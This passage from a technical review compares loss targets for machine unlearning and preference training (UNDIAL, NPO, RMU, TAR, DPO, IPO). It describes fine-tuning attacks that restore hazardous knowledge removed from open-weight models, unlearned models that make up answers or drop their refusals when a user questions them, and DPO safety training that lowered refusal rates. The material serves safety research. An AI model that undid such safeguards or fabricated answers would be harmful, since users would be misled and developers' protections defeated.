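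UNDIAL also preserved utility better under repeated unlearning requests. When Dong and colleagues unlearned one batch of articles after another, UNDIAL's utility score stayed above 0.4, while the scores of the competing methods fell close to zero, even for those with a retain loss.

Their other main test used GPT-Neo, a family of older and smaller models, and 15,000 passages that these models are known to have memorised. The table gives results for the smallest model, with 125 million parameters. "Recovered text" measures how much of a memorised passage the model reproduces when given its beginning. MAUVE measures how similar the model's writing is to human writing, and a higher score is better. The last column is average accuracy on six comprehension benchmarks.

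| Method and setting | Recovered text | MAUVE | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.202 | 0.718 | 0.503 |
| Gradient ascent, 3 epochs | 0.092 | 0.119 | 0.489 |
| Gradient ascent, 5 epochs | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.404 |
| NPO, 1 epoch | 0.114 | 0.685 | 0.515 |
| NPO, 2 epochs | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.421 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 | 0.500 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 | 0.499 |
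| UNDIAL, γ = 30 | 0.013 | 0.437 | 0.498 |

At their weakest settings, NPO and UNDIAL have similar MAUVE scores (0.685 and 0.674). Doubling NPO's strength lowers its score to 0.026, while raising UNDIAL's strength tenfold lowers its score only to 0.437.

This contrast is weaker evidence than it appears because the comparison varies a different setting for each method. For NPO it varies training time, and a second epoch pushes an open-ended objective further in the same direction. UNDIAL's γ changes the target, which hardly moves once γ passes 10, so the formula predicts the small drop between γ = 10 and γ = 30. The MUSE curves are a fairer comparison because they track all the methods over longer training.

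UNDIAL's stronger settings also degraded the generated text, though almost none of this showed up in the comprehension benchmarks. MAUVE fell by about 40%, and perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the generated text is, rose from 17 to 65. Larger models degraded less. With γ = 10, MAUVE fell from 0.781 to 0.736 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and from 0.800 to 0.774 for one with 2.7 billion.

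These runs probably did not reach their targets. After unlearning with γ = 10, the 1.3-billion-parameter model still ranked the memorised token first at 78% of positions, down from 95%. Under that target, a token stays in first place only if the original model gave it more than e^10 (about 22,000) times the probability of the runner-up. Few tokens are likely to have had so large a lead. Some of UNDIAL's stability on GPT-Neo may therefore come from stopping early, which would make any method more stable.

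Other comparisons put UNDIAL in the middle, as Dorna and colleagues' combined ranking did. Vasilev and colleagues found that Unilogit did better than both UNDIAL and NPO, but plain gradient ascent nearly matched Unilogit on a benchmark about famous people, where no retain set was available. They note that the methods differ most when a lot has to be forgotten. An endpoint should help most in that case, because a short, mild run of gradient ascent ends before it can do much damage.

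### The uniform distribution and unseen data

The simplest target needs no model at all. If there are C possible outputs, the uniform distribution U gives each a probability of 1/C, and the reverse KL divergence from the model's distribution p is

KL(p‖U) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / (1/C) ) = log C − H(p),

where H(p) is the entropy of p. Minimising this divergence is the same as maximising entropy. The loss lies between 0, when p is uniform, and log C, when the model is certain of one output.

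A language model trained all the way to this objective would output noise, so the objective is useful only if training goes part of the way. In *Get Confused Cautiously*, Zhang, Liu and Patras (2024) trained partway on the same GPT-Neo passages that Dong and colleagues used. Gradient ascent lowered the smallest model's MAUVE from 0.702 to 0.011, and adding retain data raised it to no more than 0.038. Maximising entropy kept MAUVE at 0.610 and cut the recovered text from 0.212 to 0.065. The model still ranked the memorised token first at 62% of positions, down from 79%, so its predictions remained far from uniform. The loss may not fully explain these results, because Zhang, Liu and Patras also updated only the few blocks of the network that their selection rule chose, leaving the rest unchanged.

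They also argue that maximising entropy gives steadier gradients than label smoothing, which has the same uniform endpoint but uses forward KL. Their version of label smoothing sums −log p over the whole vocabulary, so the gradient on each logit is proportional to |V|p − 1. This gradient is large only because they sum the loss instead of averaging it. Dividing by |V| gives p − 1/|V|, which is always below 1.

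Forward and reverse KL to the uniform distribution differ more meaningfully when the model is nearly certain. With two possible outputs and p = 0.999, the gradient on the logit is 0.499 under forward KL, but p(1 − p) log(p/(1 − p)), or about 0.007, under reverse KL. Maximising entropy is equivalent to minimising reverse KL, so it changes the most firmly memorised tokens very slowly at first. This may help preserve the model, but it also delays forgetting.

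*Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning* (Khosrowshahli, Asobiela and colleagues, 2026) compares the uniform target with one taken from unseen data. Its method, RAUL, averages the model's predictions on a held-out set of images and trains the model to give that average for every image in the forget set. The researchers tested it on a ResNet-18 image classifier and CIFAR-10, a dataset of images in ten classes.

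The table covers the harder task, forgetting half of the training images. The average gap combines four differences from a retrained model: error on forgotten images, accuracy on kept images, accuracy on test images, and the success of a membership inference attack. The figures after ± show the spread across runs.

| Method | Average gap | Error on forgotten images (%) | Accuracy on kept images (%) |
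|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0 | 19.5 | 100 |
| Gradient ascent | 49.19 | 55.8 ± 51.1 | 44.3 ± 51.0 |
| Further training on kept images only | 10.77 | 3.9 ± 5.7 | 97.8 ± 3.5 |
| Uniform target, fixed weights | 10.70 | 1.6 ± 1.7 | 99.1 ± 1.1 |
| Uniform target, projected gradients | 6.75 | 11.2 ± 6.7 | 90.6 ± 5.5 |
| Held-out target, projected gradients | 9.22 | 2.0 ± 2.2 | 98.9 ± 1.3 |

The gap between 49.19 and 6.75 is large, but the runs differ mainly in learning rate, which varied fortyfold across gradient ascent's five runs and fiftyfold across RAUL's. A spread of 51 percentage points around a mean of 56 is possible only if nearly every gradient ascent run either barely changed the model or wrecked it. The averages therefore measure how badly each method does when developers choose the learning rate carelessly. Bounded targets are much safer in that respect, but the table provides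 little evidence of how a well-tuned run of gradient ascent would compare.

It also doesn't show that a bounded target is enough to produce forgetting. With fixed weights on the forget and retain losses, training toward the uniform target did no better than training on the kept images alone. The improvement to 6.75 came from a procedure that projects the two gradients so that a step towards one goal does not undo progress on the other. Even with this procedure, the model trained toward the held-out target barely forgot anything: its error on the forgotten images was 2%, against 19.5% for the retrained model. The held-out target worked better when only a tenth of the images had to be forgotten, with an error of 6.5% against 5.7%.

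The retrained classifier labels about 80% of the forgotten pictures correctly, and neither target resembles this behavior. Averaging predictions over a held-out set loses this accuracy. If the held-out images are spread evenly over the ten classes, their average prediction is close to 10% for each class, even when every individual prediction is confident, so the held-out target is nearly the same as the uniform target. Khosrowshahli and colleagues study image classifiers with ten possible outputs and leave language models to future work.

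### High entropy as a defence against later fine-tuning

Entropy has also replaced an open-ended loss in work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune to restore whatever the developers removed. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduces TAR, a method that tries to prevent this by simulating the attack during training. At each of 750 outer steps, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model on hazardous text for 64 inner steps. TAR measures a loss at points along the attacker's path, then adjusts the weights the attack started from so that the next attack is less effective.

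An earlier method negated the attacker's cross-entropy, so the defender's objective was to make the attacker's loss as high as possible. Tamirisa and colleagues dropped this objective because maximising cross-entropy can diverge and because, even with a clamp to prevent that, the defence worked only at the very start of the attack. The attacker's loss rose sharply at the first inner step but was low again soon afterwards. When they instead trained the model to have high entropy after the attack, the attacker's loss eventually stayed high over all 64 steps.

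Part of the reason may be that the defender's loss averages over the steps of the attack. If one term can grow without limit, an enormous value at the first step can make up for low values at all the others. Entropy cannot exceed log |V|, so once it reaches that maximum at one step, the average can improve only through the other steps. This can't be the whole explanation, because the clamp also limited the cross-entropy version. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that the choice of target matters than that a limit is sufficient.

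The defence lasted far longer than the 64 steps of simulated attack used in training. In one attack on a model with its biosecurity knowledge removed, entropy stayed close to the maximum for about 200 steps, and the attacker's loss stayed at 7 or above for all 1,000 steps. The same attack undid an older safeguard in under 20 steps. After 26 kinds of attack, the defended model averaged 35% accuracy on hazardous biology questions, compared with 70% for an undefended model and 25% for guessing. A baseline that maximised entropy without simulating attacks went back up to 66%, so the uniform target alone does not make a model resistant to tampering.

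TAR substantially reduces a model's general ability. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 67% to 55% for the biosecurity model, and by about 11 percentage points on average across three hazardous subjects. Its protection was consistent for 500 steps of fine-tuning, but at 1,000 steps it varied with the order in which the attacker's data arrived. Tamirisa and colleagues also warn that honest users could get a poor model if their fine-tuning data happened to contain some restricted material.

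### Refusals and random activations

A noisy answer may be acceptable from a stolen or tampered model, but a chatbot's ordinary users need something better. The most direct solution is to train on refusals. Developers pair each question about the forgotten material with a reply such as "I don't know", drawn from a list of templates, and minimise the usual prediction loss on that reply. Training can approach this target but never reach it, as with any fixed text.

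RMU instead sets its target inside the network. A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns a token into a long vector of numbers called activations. RMU minimises

L_RMU = E[ (1/L) Σ_t ‖M(t) − c·u‖² ],

where M(t) is the activation vector for token t at a chosen layer, L is the number of tokens in the text, u is a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, and c sets the length of the target vector. The push is proportional to the distance from c·u and reverses if the activations overshoot. RMU therefore has an endpoint for the activations, but nothing in the loss determines what text the later layers will produce from them.

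*Unlearners Can Lie* tests how models treated in these ways answer users. It compares nine methods from three families (refusal training, randomised activations, and gradient ascent with its variants) on biology questions from WMDP, a benchmark of weapons-related knowledge. The study measures how often a model says it doesn't know, and how often it sticks to that answer when the user asks whether it is really sure.

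| Model | Refuses at first (%) | Still refuses after the follow-up (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| RMU | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Entropy maximisation with a retain loss | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4 | 26.2 |
| RMU, then a refusal direction | 60.9 | 45.4 |
| BLUR (a variant of RMU), then a refusal direction | 64.3 | 63.0 |

RMU removed the knowledge and preserved general ability better than most of the other methods, but the resulting model almost never answered that it lacked the knowledge. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because it caused heart problems, it generated a made-up description of the drug.

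Refusal training alone had the opposite fault of hiding the knowledge without removing it. The model said "I don't know" to many open questions but still answered multiple-choice questions about the same facts correctly. Applying refusal training after RMU avoided this problem because RMU had already removed the knowledge, but the model abandoned about three in five of its refusals when asked the follow-up question.

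The gradient ascent family did worst on ordinary ability and often produced strings of repeated symbols. At first, these models seemed the most honest on multiple-choice questions, because they frequently chose option E, "I don't know". When the researchers replaced the text of option E with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California, the models chose it about as often, which showed that they were favoring the last letter regardless of its text. With the options in random order, the NPO model picked "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7% of the time, and SimNPO picked them 20.8% and 19.9% of the time. Guessing among five options would give 20%. The entropy of the model's first token was also very low, meaning that the model concentrated its probability on an arbitrary answer.

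The study's own method, ReVa, keeps RMU's loss but replaces the random direction u. It records an RMU-treated model's activations on 20 questions it refuses to answer, extracts a common direction from them, and trains the model to produce activations along that direction whenever the forgotten material comes up. As the last two rows of the table show, models kept refusing after the follow-up much more often with ReVa than with refusal training. ReVa also took about 6 minutes of computation, compared with 211 for a standard refusal method. The effect did not extend to multiple-choice questions, where the treated RMU model chose "I don't know" only 7% of the time. The study did not examine whether later fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back.

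### What a good target would be

The original model in that study refused only 1.9% of the questions, and it surely couldn't answer all the rest correctly, so a model retrained without any biology would probably make up answers too. The answers made up by the RMU model may therefore match the retrained model's well, but they still mislead people, so no single target can both match the retrained model and avoid misleading people.

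The appropriate standard depends on why the developers want the text removed. For private or copyrighted text, there is a strong case for matching the retrained model, because a conspicuous refusal can reveal that there was something about a person to remove. For hazardous knowledge, resembling a retrained model has little value. A consistent refusal is more useful, provided that another part of the training has removed the underlying knowledge.

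Research on image generators has gone furthest on the question of what should replace a removed item. Leghettas and Püschel (2026), in *BEND*, point out that training towards a fixed pattern of noise prevents the collapse that gradient ascent causes, but moves the model away from the one that retraining without the item would produce. ReTrack, the leading earlier method, instead uses a weighted average of the most similar remaining images as the target. On Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, Leghettas and Püschel found that this average was effectively a single image, the one nearest to the image being removed. Memorised images tend to have near-duplicates in the training data, and for 10 of 48 memorised images, the replacement was similar enough to the original to count as a copy.

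Instead, they use the plain average of the remaining images for the same prompt. Matching an average too exactly produces blurred pictures, so they also changed the loss to weight overall composition more heavily than fine detail. One model trained this way forgot all 48 images with no loss of picture quality, while ReTrack's quality scores were clearly lower. RAUL's held-out target has a more extreme version of the blurring problem because it averages over unrelated images from every class. A target based on unseen data probably needs examples that are close to the forgotten item but not copies of it. Yao's loss band for language models meets this condition because it is set from similar unseen texts.

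How training measures distance from the target also affects the result. Novello, Fontana and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence*, trained image generators to treat a forbidden concept as if it were a permitted one, using a broad family of divergences. These all have the same optimum, but their gradients far from it differ greatly in size. The squared Hellinger distance multiplies the usual gradient by e^(−m), where m is the squared error, and the χ² divergence multiplies it by e^m. The Hellinger version, which takes small steps on the examples furthest from the target, consistently beat the standard loss. The choice of divergence matters because unlearning runs are short and usually stop well before the optimum.

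Novello and colleagues also report that researchers disagree about which permitted concept to substitute. Substituting a closely related concept gives users a relevant picture, but later fine-tuning restores the forbidden concept more easily. Substituting a distant concept is harder to undo, but the picture has little to do with the request. Developers who release their weights therefore have more reason to choose a distant concept, while those who keep control of the model can use a related one.

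## Preference pairs with unlimited and with fixed margins

Preference training relies on comparisons because people can usually say which of two answers is better, while the distribution a model should produce is hard to write down. To make a model less harmful, developers take a dangerous or abusive request, collect two answers to it, and ask a human or an AI rater which is preferable. Training then makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A comparison gives only the order of the two answers, so the training objective must set how far apart to move their probabilities.

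### A margin that keeps growing

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, is the best-known method. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, which gives each answer y a score s(y) and assumes that people prefer y_w to y_l with probability σ(s(y_w) − s(y_l)). Suppose developers trained a model to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength τ on its KL divergence from the reference model. The best possible model would give each answer a probability proportional to r(y)e^(s(y)/τ), where r is again the reference model's probability. It follows that s(y) equals τ log(p(y)/r(y)) plus a constant, and the constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another. DPO can therefore drop the scores and train the model directly. The result is the loss given in the section on unlearning, with τ in place of β and without the constant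 factor:

L_DPO = E[ −log σ(τh) ], where h = log( p(y_w)/r(y_w) ) − log( p(y_l)/r(y_l) ).

The margin h starts at zero and measures how much training has widened the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. Training has multiplied the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by e^h.

With τ = 0.1, the loss is 0.69 when h = 0, 0.47 when h = 5 and 0.007 when h = 50. The gradient with respect to h shrinks in magnitude from 0.05 to 0.0007 over that range but never reaches zero. If no rater contradicts the label, the loss keeps falling as h goes to infinity.

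The KL penalty in the derivation doesn't prevent this, though it ought to. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) explain why in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a unanimous preference requires an infinite difference in scores, and infinity divided by τ is still infinite, so the optimal probability of the rejected answer is zero for every value of τ.

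Small datasets make unanimity common. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three raters will all choose it about half the time, and a pair with a single label always looks unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that conventional reinforcement learning is less affected because it trains a separate reward model. Developers regularise that model, so its scores stay finite. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

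### A margin of fixed size

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), changes what the model maximises. If a share q of raters prefers an answer, DPO in effect rewards the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), which are infinite when q = 1. IPO rewards q itself, which cannot exceed 1. The loss for a set of labelled pairs is

L_IPO = E[ ( h − 1/(2τ) )² ].

The 2 in the target appears because each comparison counts twice, once in each order. The target for h is 1/τ in one order and 0 in the other, so the best compromise is halfway between them.

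With τ = 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5. Training raises the odds of the preferred answer by a factor of e^5, or about 148, and then stops. If the margin h exceeds 5, training lowers it. When raters disagree about a pair, the optimal margin is log(q/(1 − q))/τ under DPO and (2q − 1)/(2τ) under IPO. The table gives both for τ = 0.1, assuming the two answers are compared only with each other.

| Share preferring the first answer | DPO margin | Change in odds | IPO margin | Change in odds |
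|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | × 58 | 1 | × 2.7 |
| 80% | 13.9 | × 1 million | 3 | × 20 |
| 99% | 46 | × 9 × 10¹⁹ | 4.9 | × 134 |
| 100% | Infinite | No limit | 5 | × 148 |

DPO has an endpoint in every row except the last, but the endpoint at 80% agreement is of little practical use. A model that reached it would make the preferred answer a million times more likely relative to its rival, which would turn a moderate preference into a near certainty.

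Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on a toy problem with three possible answers, a, b and c. The data contained one comparison of each pair, with a beating b and c, and b beating c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO gave a with near certainty at every value of τ they tried. IPO stayed close to the uniform reference when τ was large and moved away from it as τ shrank. The results confirm the theory, but the experiment did not involve a language model.

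A fixed margin restrains a model only if it is reasonably small. With τ = 0.01, the target is 50 and the odds may change by a factor of 5 × 10²¹. Answer length also matters, as it does for NPO. A margin of 5 is a large change for a one-word answer, but spread over 100 tokens it changes each token's log-probability by only 0.05.

### What the margin leaves free

Neither loss depends on the absolute probabilities of the two answers. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) point out in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* that multiplying both probabilities by the same number leaves the margin unchanged.

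Suppose the reference model gives the preferred and rejected answers a probability of 0.30 each, and all other answers share the remaining 0.40. A model that gives them 0.596 and 0.004 has a margin of 5, which is IPO's optimum for τ = 0.1, so its loss is zero. A model that gives them 0.0298 and 0.0002 has the same margin and the same loss, even though it puts 97% of its probability on answers that no rater has seen.

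Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique optimum if the comparisons cover every answer the reference model can give, and show that it has infinitely many if they leave some out. A language model can write far more answers than any dataset contains, so in practice many models are optimal under IPO, and other features of the training determine which one it reaches. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the KL regularisation fails in IPO as well as in DPO. They propose adding ordinary prediction training on the data used to train the reference model, which constrains the probabilities themselves.

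*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies the effects of this freedom during training. It defines likelihood displacement as the loss falling as intended while the preferred answers become less likely on average. The displacement is benign if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, such as a different spelling of "yes", and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

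A simplified example shows how probability can move to an answer with the opposite meaning. A language model summarises the text so far as a hidden vector and compares it with a vector for each token to get the token's logit. Suppose the vectors have a single component that measures agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Developers train the model to prefer "No" to "Never". Increasing the hidden vector by 1 adds 1 to the logit of "Yes", subtracts 1 from "No" and subtracts 2 from "Never". This lowers the loss by widening the margin between "No" and "Never" by 1, but it also makes "Yes" more probable relative to both.

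If the model starts with probabilities of 0.85 for "No", 0.05 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes", it reaches a margin of 5 after five units. At that point the IPO loss is zero, but the model answers "Yes" 99.96% of the time, so the fixed margin has not prevented the failure.

Razin and colleagues prove this more generally. The more similar the two answers' vectors are, the more the training step cancels what they have in common, and the more probability the preferred answer tends to lose. They also prove that for one-token answers, the preferred answer cannot become less likely if training adjusts only the token vectors and leaves the hidden vector fixed. Displacement therefore comes from changing the hidden vector, an internal state that all the possible answers share.

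### Tests on single words

To find out how little it takes to cause displacement, Razin and colleagues trained three models to prefer one word over another on a single prompt, which asked whether the model would agree with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model briefly on the preferred kind of answer, then ran DPO for 100 steps with τ = 0.1 or IPO with τ = 0.01. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability at any point in training, averaged over runs with different prompts.

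| Model | Preferred over rejected | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | 0.88 to 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | 0.62 to 0.59 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | 0.99 to 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | 0.91 to 0.66 |

Displacement occurs even when a model is trained on a single prompt with one-word answers, so it doesn't require limited model capacity, many examples or long answers, which earlier researchers had blamed. The outcome was worse when the preferred and rejected words were similar. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes", while training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" mostly moved probability to other forms of "yes".

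The harm was sometimes temporary. In the OLMo-1B runs with DPO, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average by step 5, but by step 25 variants of "no" had gained the most. The result of a short run can depend heavily on when it stops, and an endpoint should remove this weakness.

IPO caused smaller falls in probability than DPO in most rows, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fixed margin. Razin and colleagues gave IPO a tenth of DPO's learning rate because higher rates made it unstable. They also set its target margin at 50, which hardly limits a one-word answer. When they tried larger values of τ, which make the target margin smaller, the probabilities barely changed. A tight margin may therefore prevent displacement largely because the model learns little.

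### Refusal training that lowered refusals

The same study shows that displacement can undermine safety training. Razin and colleagues started with two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model generated two answers to each of about 370 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. If both answers were of the same type, a reward model ranked them. The researchers then trained each model with DPO for one pass through its own pairs.

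The refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Rates fell similarly on prompts held out of training. The training had no other goal that could have competed with refusing.

The cause appears to be that over 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. Both answers in such a pair refuse, but the loss rewards only the difference between them, as it would if the model were trained to prefer "No" to "Never". Razin and colleagues found the same problem when they trained separately on pairs of two harmful answers.

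They tried three remedies. The first added a loss term for ordinary prediction of the preferred answers, which prevented the drop. The second used pairs in which people had labelled one answer as a refusal and the other as compliance, and displacement did not occur. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs whose two answers were least similar by their measure, which raised refusal rates more than the extra loss term did. The measure, the CHES score, sums the hidden vectors along each answer, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. On a general preference dataset, it correctly ranked groups of 512 pairs by how much displacement they would cause, while counting differing characters or words did not.

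The size of the drop probably reflects the high learning rate. Razin and colleagues considered five rates and chose the highest at which the loss still decreased. They used a rate one-fifth as high for the human-labelled pairs. The filtered set had the same high rate as the full dataset, but it contained fewer than 20 pairs and so involved much less training. Even so, the drop on the full dataset occurred while the loss was improving, so a developer watching only the loss would have thought the run was succeeding.

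Because DPO often improves general helpfulness, Razin and colleagues suggested that displacement is frequently harmless in that setting. Displacement is more dangerous in safety training because the alternative to a refusal is often compliance. Methods such as DPO and IPO, in their usual form, also cannot detect the problem. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) notes that these methods use only the answers in the dataset and draw no new samples from the model during training. If a harmful answer outside the dataset becomes more likely, it never appears in a comparison, so training does not correct it.

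Later researchers have looked for remedies in the loss as well as the data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) adds an adjustable function to DPO to counter displacement, and *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (2025) finds that how the probabilities move depends strongly on the model's starting point. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) offers another justification for the extra prediction term, a theoretical guarantee against over-optimisation, which a later section discusses.

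### Pairs that need different margins

IPO can also stop too early. It measures the margin relative to the reference model, so a target of 5 corrects a wrong ranking only if the rejected answer starts out less than 148 times as likely as the preferred one. If it starts out 1,000 times as likely, it will still be about seven times as likely at IPO's optimum. Such gaps arise easily with long answers. If two answers have an average probability of 0.5 per token and the rejected one is 20 tokens shorter, it starts out about a million times as likely.

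DPO puts no limit on the margin, so a long enough run would eventually reverse any ranking. But its gradient shrinks as the margin grows, even if the model still ranks the rejected answer higher, and Razin and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO failed to correct a model's rankings. So a training run of ordinary length may not fix the hardest pairs, even with an unlimited objective.

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, makes a related criticism of IPO's single target. The target is too large when the true difference in score between two answers is below 0.5, which corresponds to about 62% of raters agreeing, and too small when the difference is above 0.5. Rho argues that a target that is too small can make IPO too conservative on informative pairs. The criticism applies to a pair with one label. With many raters per pair, IPO's optimum would shrink as disagreement increased, as in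 the table of margins above.

Several methods adapt the margin to the pair:

- *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) requires the preferred answer to lead by an amount that depends on how strongly raters prefer it.
- β-DPO adjusts τ for each batch according to the average margin the model has reached. Rho warns that τ can become negative on a batch of difficult pairs, which would reverse the direction of training.
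- Rho's method, MADPO, first trains a reward model to estimate the difference in score, m, for each pair. It then multiplies the DPO loss by σ(cm)/σ(m), where c is above 1 for close pairs and below 1 for obvious ones. If the reward model strongly disagrees with the label, the weight is fixed at 1, because it could otherwise grow without limit.

Rho compared MADPO with DPO, IPO and β-DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts. MADPO did best at every sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Its net win rate was about 5% better than β-DPO's, the strongest competitor, at standard temperatures and 11.3% better at a high one. Most of the improvement came from pushing harder on close pairs. Weakening the push on obvious pairs mattered mainly when the model always chose its most likely next token.

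These results favour adapting the margin, but they are not evidence for giving it a finite target. Multiplying a pair's loss by a positive weight changes the size of the gradient but not its direction, so a pair with a single label still has no finite optimum under MADPO. A finite target arises only across many similar pairs with conflicting labels. The results also come from summarisation, where displacement may do little harm, so the ranking of methods might not hold for refusals.

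### How the choice of pairs moves the endpoint

Even when IPO has a unique optimum, that optimum depends on which answers the developers chose to compare. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, work from the formula

p(y) ∝ r(y) · exp( w(y)/τ ),

where w(y) is the average rate at which answer y beats the answers in the comparison data. Changing the opponents changes w.

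Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 95% prefer B to C. A beats both B and C, but B has a higher average win rate because it beats C so heavily. With τ = 0.1, a uniform reference and equal sampling of the three answers, the optimal model gives B 60% of the time and A 37%. If the developers instead draw A and B 45% of the time each and C only 10%, with the same rater preferences and loss, A rises to 62% and B falls to 35%.

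Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed way of sampling guarantees that IPO will favour an answer that beats all the others. For any given set of preferences with such a winner, some way of sampling works, but developers would need to know a good deal about the preferences to choose it. Sampling doesn't change the ranking if preferences get stronger the further apart two answers are, as they do in the Bradley–Terry model. Sampling good answers more often can still widen the gaps between them, which makes the model give its top-ranked answers more often and reduces variety. DPO avoids this if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, because its optimal margin for each pair is then the difference in scores divided by τ, however often the pair appears.

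Developers increasingly draw the answers from the model they are training. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* analyses IPO with these fresh samples and shows that it still has an endpoint, which is now a Nash equilibrium. This is a model whose answers no other model can beat when a KL penalty is applied to both. The formula is the same as before except that w(y) depends on the final model, so developers have to solve for the endpoint instead of calculating it directly from the data.

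These limits hold only if the reference model stays fixed. If developers replace it with the newly trained model after each round, the target margin of 5 applies again from the new starting point. Each full round on the same pair then multiplies the odds by about 148, so three rounds multiply them by about 3.3 million, and further rounds raise them without limit. Chen and colleagues prove that repeated training on the model's own answers, with a changing reference, can make IPO collapse to a few answers or oscillate between favourites when preferences form a cycle. They find similar behaviour in DPO and identify settings for sampling and updating the reference that guarantee convergence.

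## Reward with a KL penalty as a target distribution

A preference pair records only which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning gives every answer a reward and trains the model to increase its average reward. If reward is the only objective, an optimal model always gives the highest-scoring answer. When several answers tie for the highest score, any mixture of them is optimal, including one that always gives the same answer.

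Suppose developers train a chatbot not to be offensive by giving offensive replies a reward of −1 and all others 0. A model that answers every message with "I see" earns the maximum reward. Korbak and colleagues argue that a better reward would not prevent this loss of variety. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible text, any probability on a second-best text would still lower the expected reward. They cite earlier research in which reward training made models repetitive or less fluent in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. They also argue that a full distribution is useful even when a user wants only the best translation, because it shows how uncertain the model is and because a model's single most probable output is often poor.

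### Deriving the optimum

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reference model. The previous section stated the resulting optimum without deriving it. With s(y) now standing for the reward, r and p for the reference model and the model in training as before, and β for the strength of the penalty (τ in the previous section), training maximises

J(p) = Σ p(y) s(y) − β Σ p(y) log( p(y) / r(y) ).

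Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(p) = −β Σ p(y) log( p(y) / ( r(y) e^(s(y)/β) ) ).

The terms r(y)e^(s(y)/β) don't add up to one. Dividing each by their sum, Z, turns them into a probability distribution,

p*(y) = r(y) e^(s(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes

J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p‖p*).

Z does not depend on the model being trained, so raising J means lowering the reverse KL divergence from the model to p*. This divergence is zero only when the two are identical, so p* is the unique optimum. Dymetman gives a short proof along these lines, which requires only that the rewards have an upper limit and that the reference model gives every answer nonzero probability.

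Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule for revising a belief given evidence. The reference model is the prior belief about what to write, e^(s(y)/β) is the weight of the evidence for answer y, and p* is the revised belief. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight. On this reading, the penalty turns reward maximisation into an update of the reference model's distribution, which would explain why the penalty preserves fluency and variety.

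This reading also separates choosing a target from approximating it. If a chatbot must never curse but should otherwise behave normally, developers can define the target without a reward by setting the probability of every text that contains a curse to zero and rescaling the rest. They can then train the model towards this target, with reinforcement learning or another method, or leave the model unchanged and resample each reply until it contains no curse. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), shows that reinforcement learning from human feedback is a special case of distribution matching, which is strictly more general.

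Korbak and colleagues think reinforcement learning with a KL penalty succeeds because it matches a target distribution. Their reasons are that maximising reward without the penalty degrades models, and that methods that match a distribution without reinforcement learning work about as well as the standard method. They acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers little help in choosing settings such as β. It also does not yet explain why, in earlier experiments, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

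### Predicting how often a behaviour will remain

The formula predicts how often the optimal model will give a particular kind of reply for a given β. Suppose 2% of the reference model's replies are offensive, with the rewards as above. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of an offensive reply by e^(−1/β). With β = 0.5, this factor is 0.135, and the rate falls to about 0.28%. With β = 0.1, it is 0.000045, and the rate falls to about one in a million. In both cases, the inoffensive replies keep their original proportions to one another.

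Developers can also work backwards from the rate they want. Dymetman recommends this for pass-or-fail rewards, because β has no obvious meaning by itself. If the reference model passes a share A of the time and the target is a share μ, the required setting is

1/β = log( μ/(1 − μ) ) + log( (1 − A)/A ).

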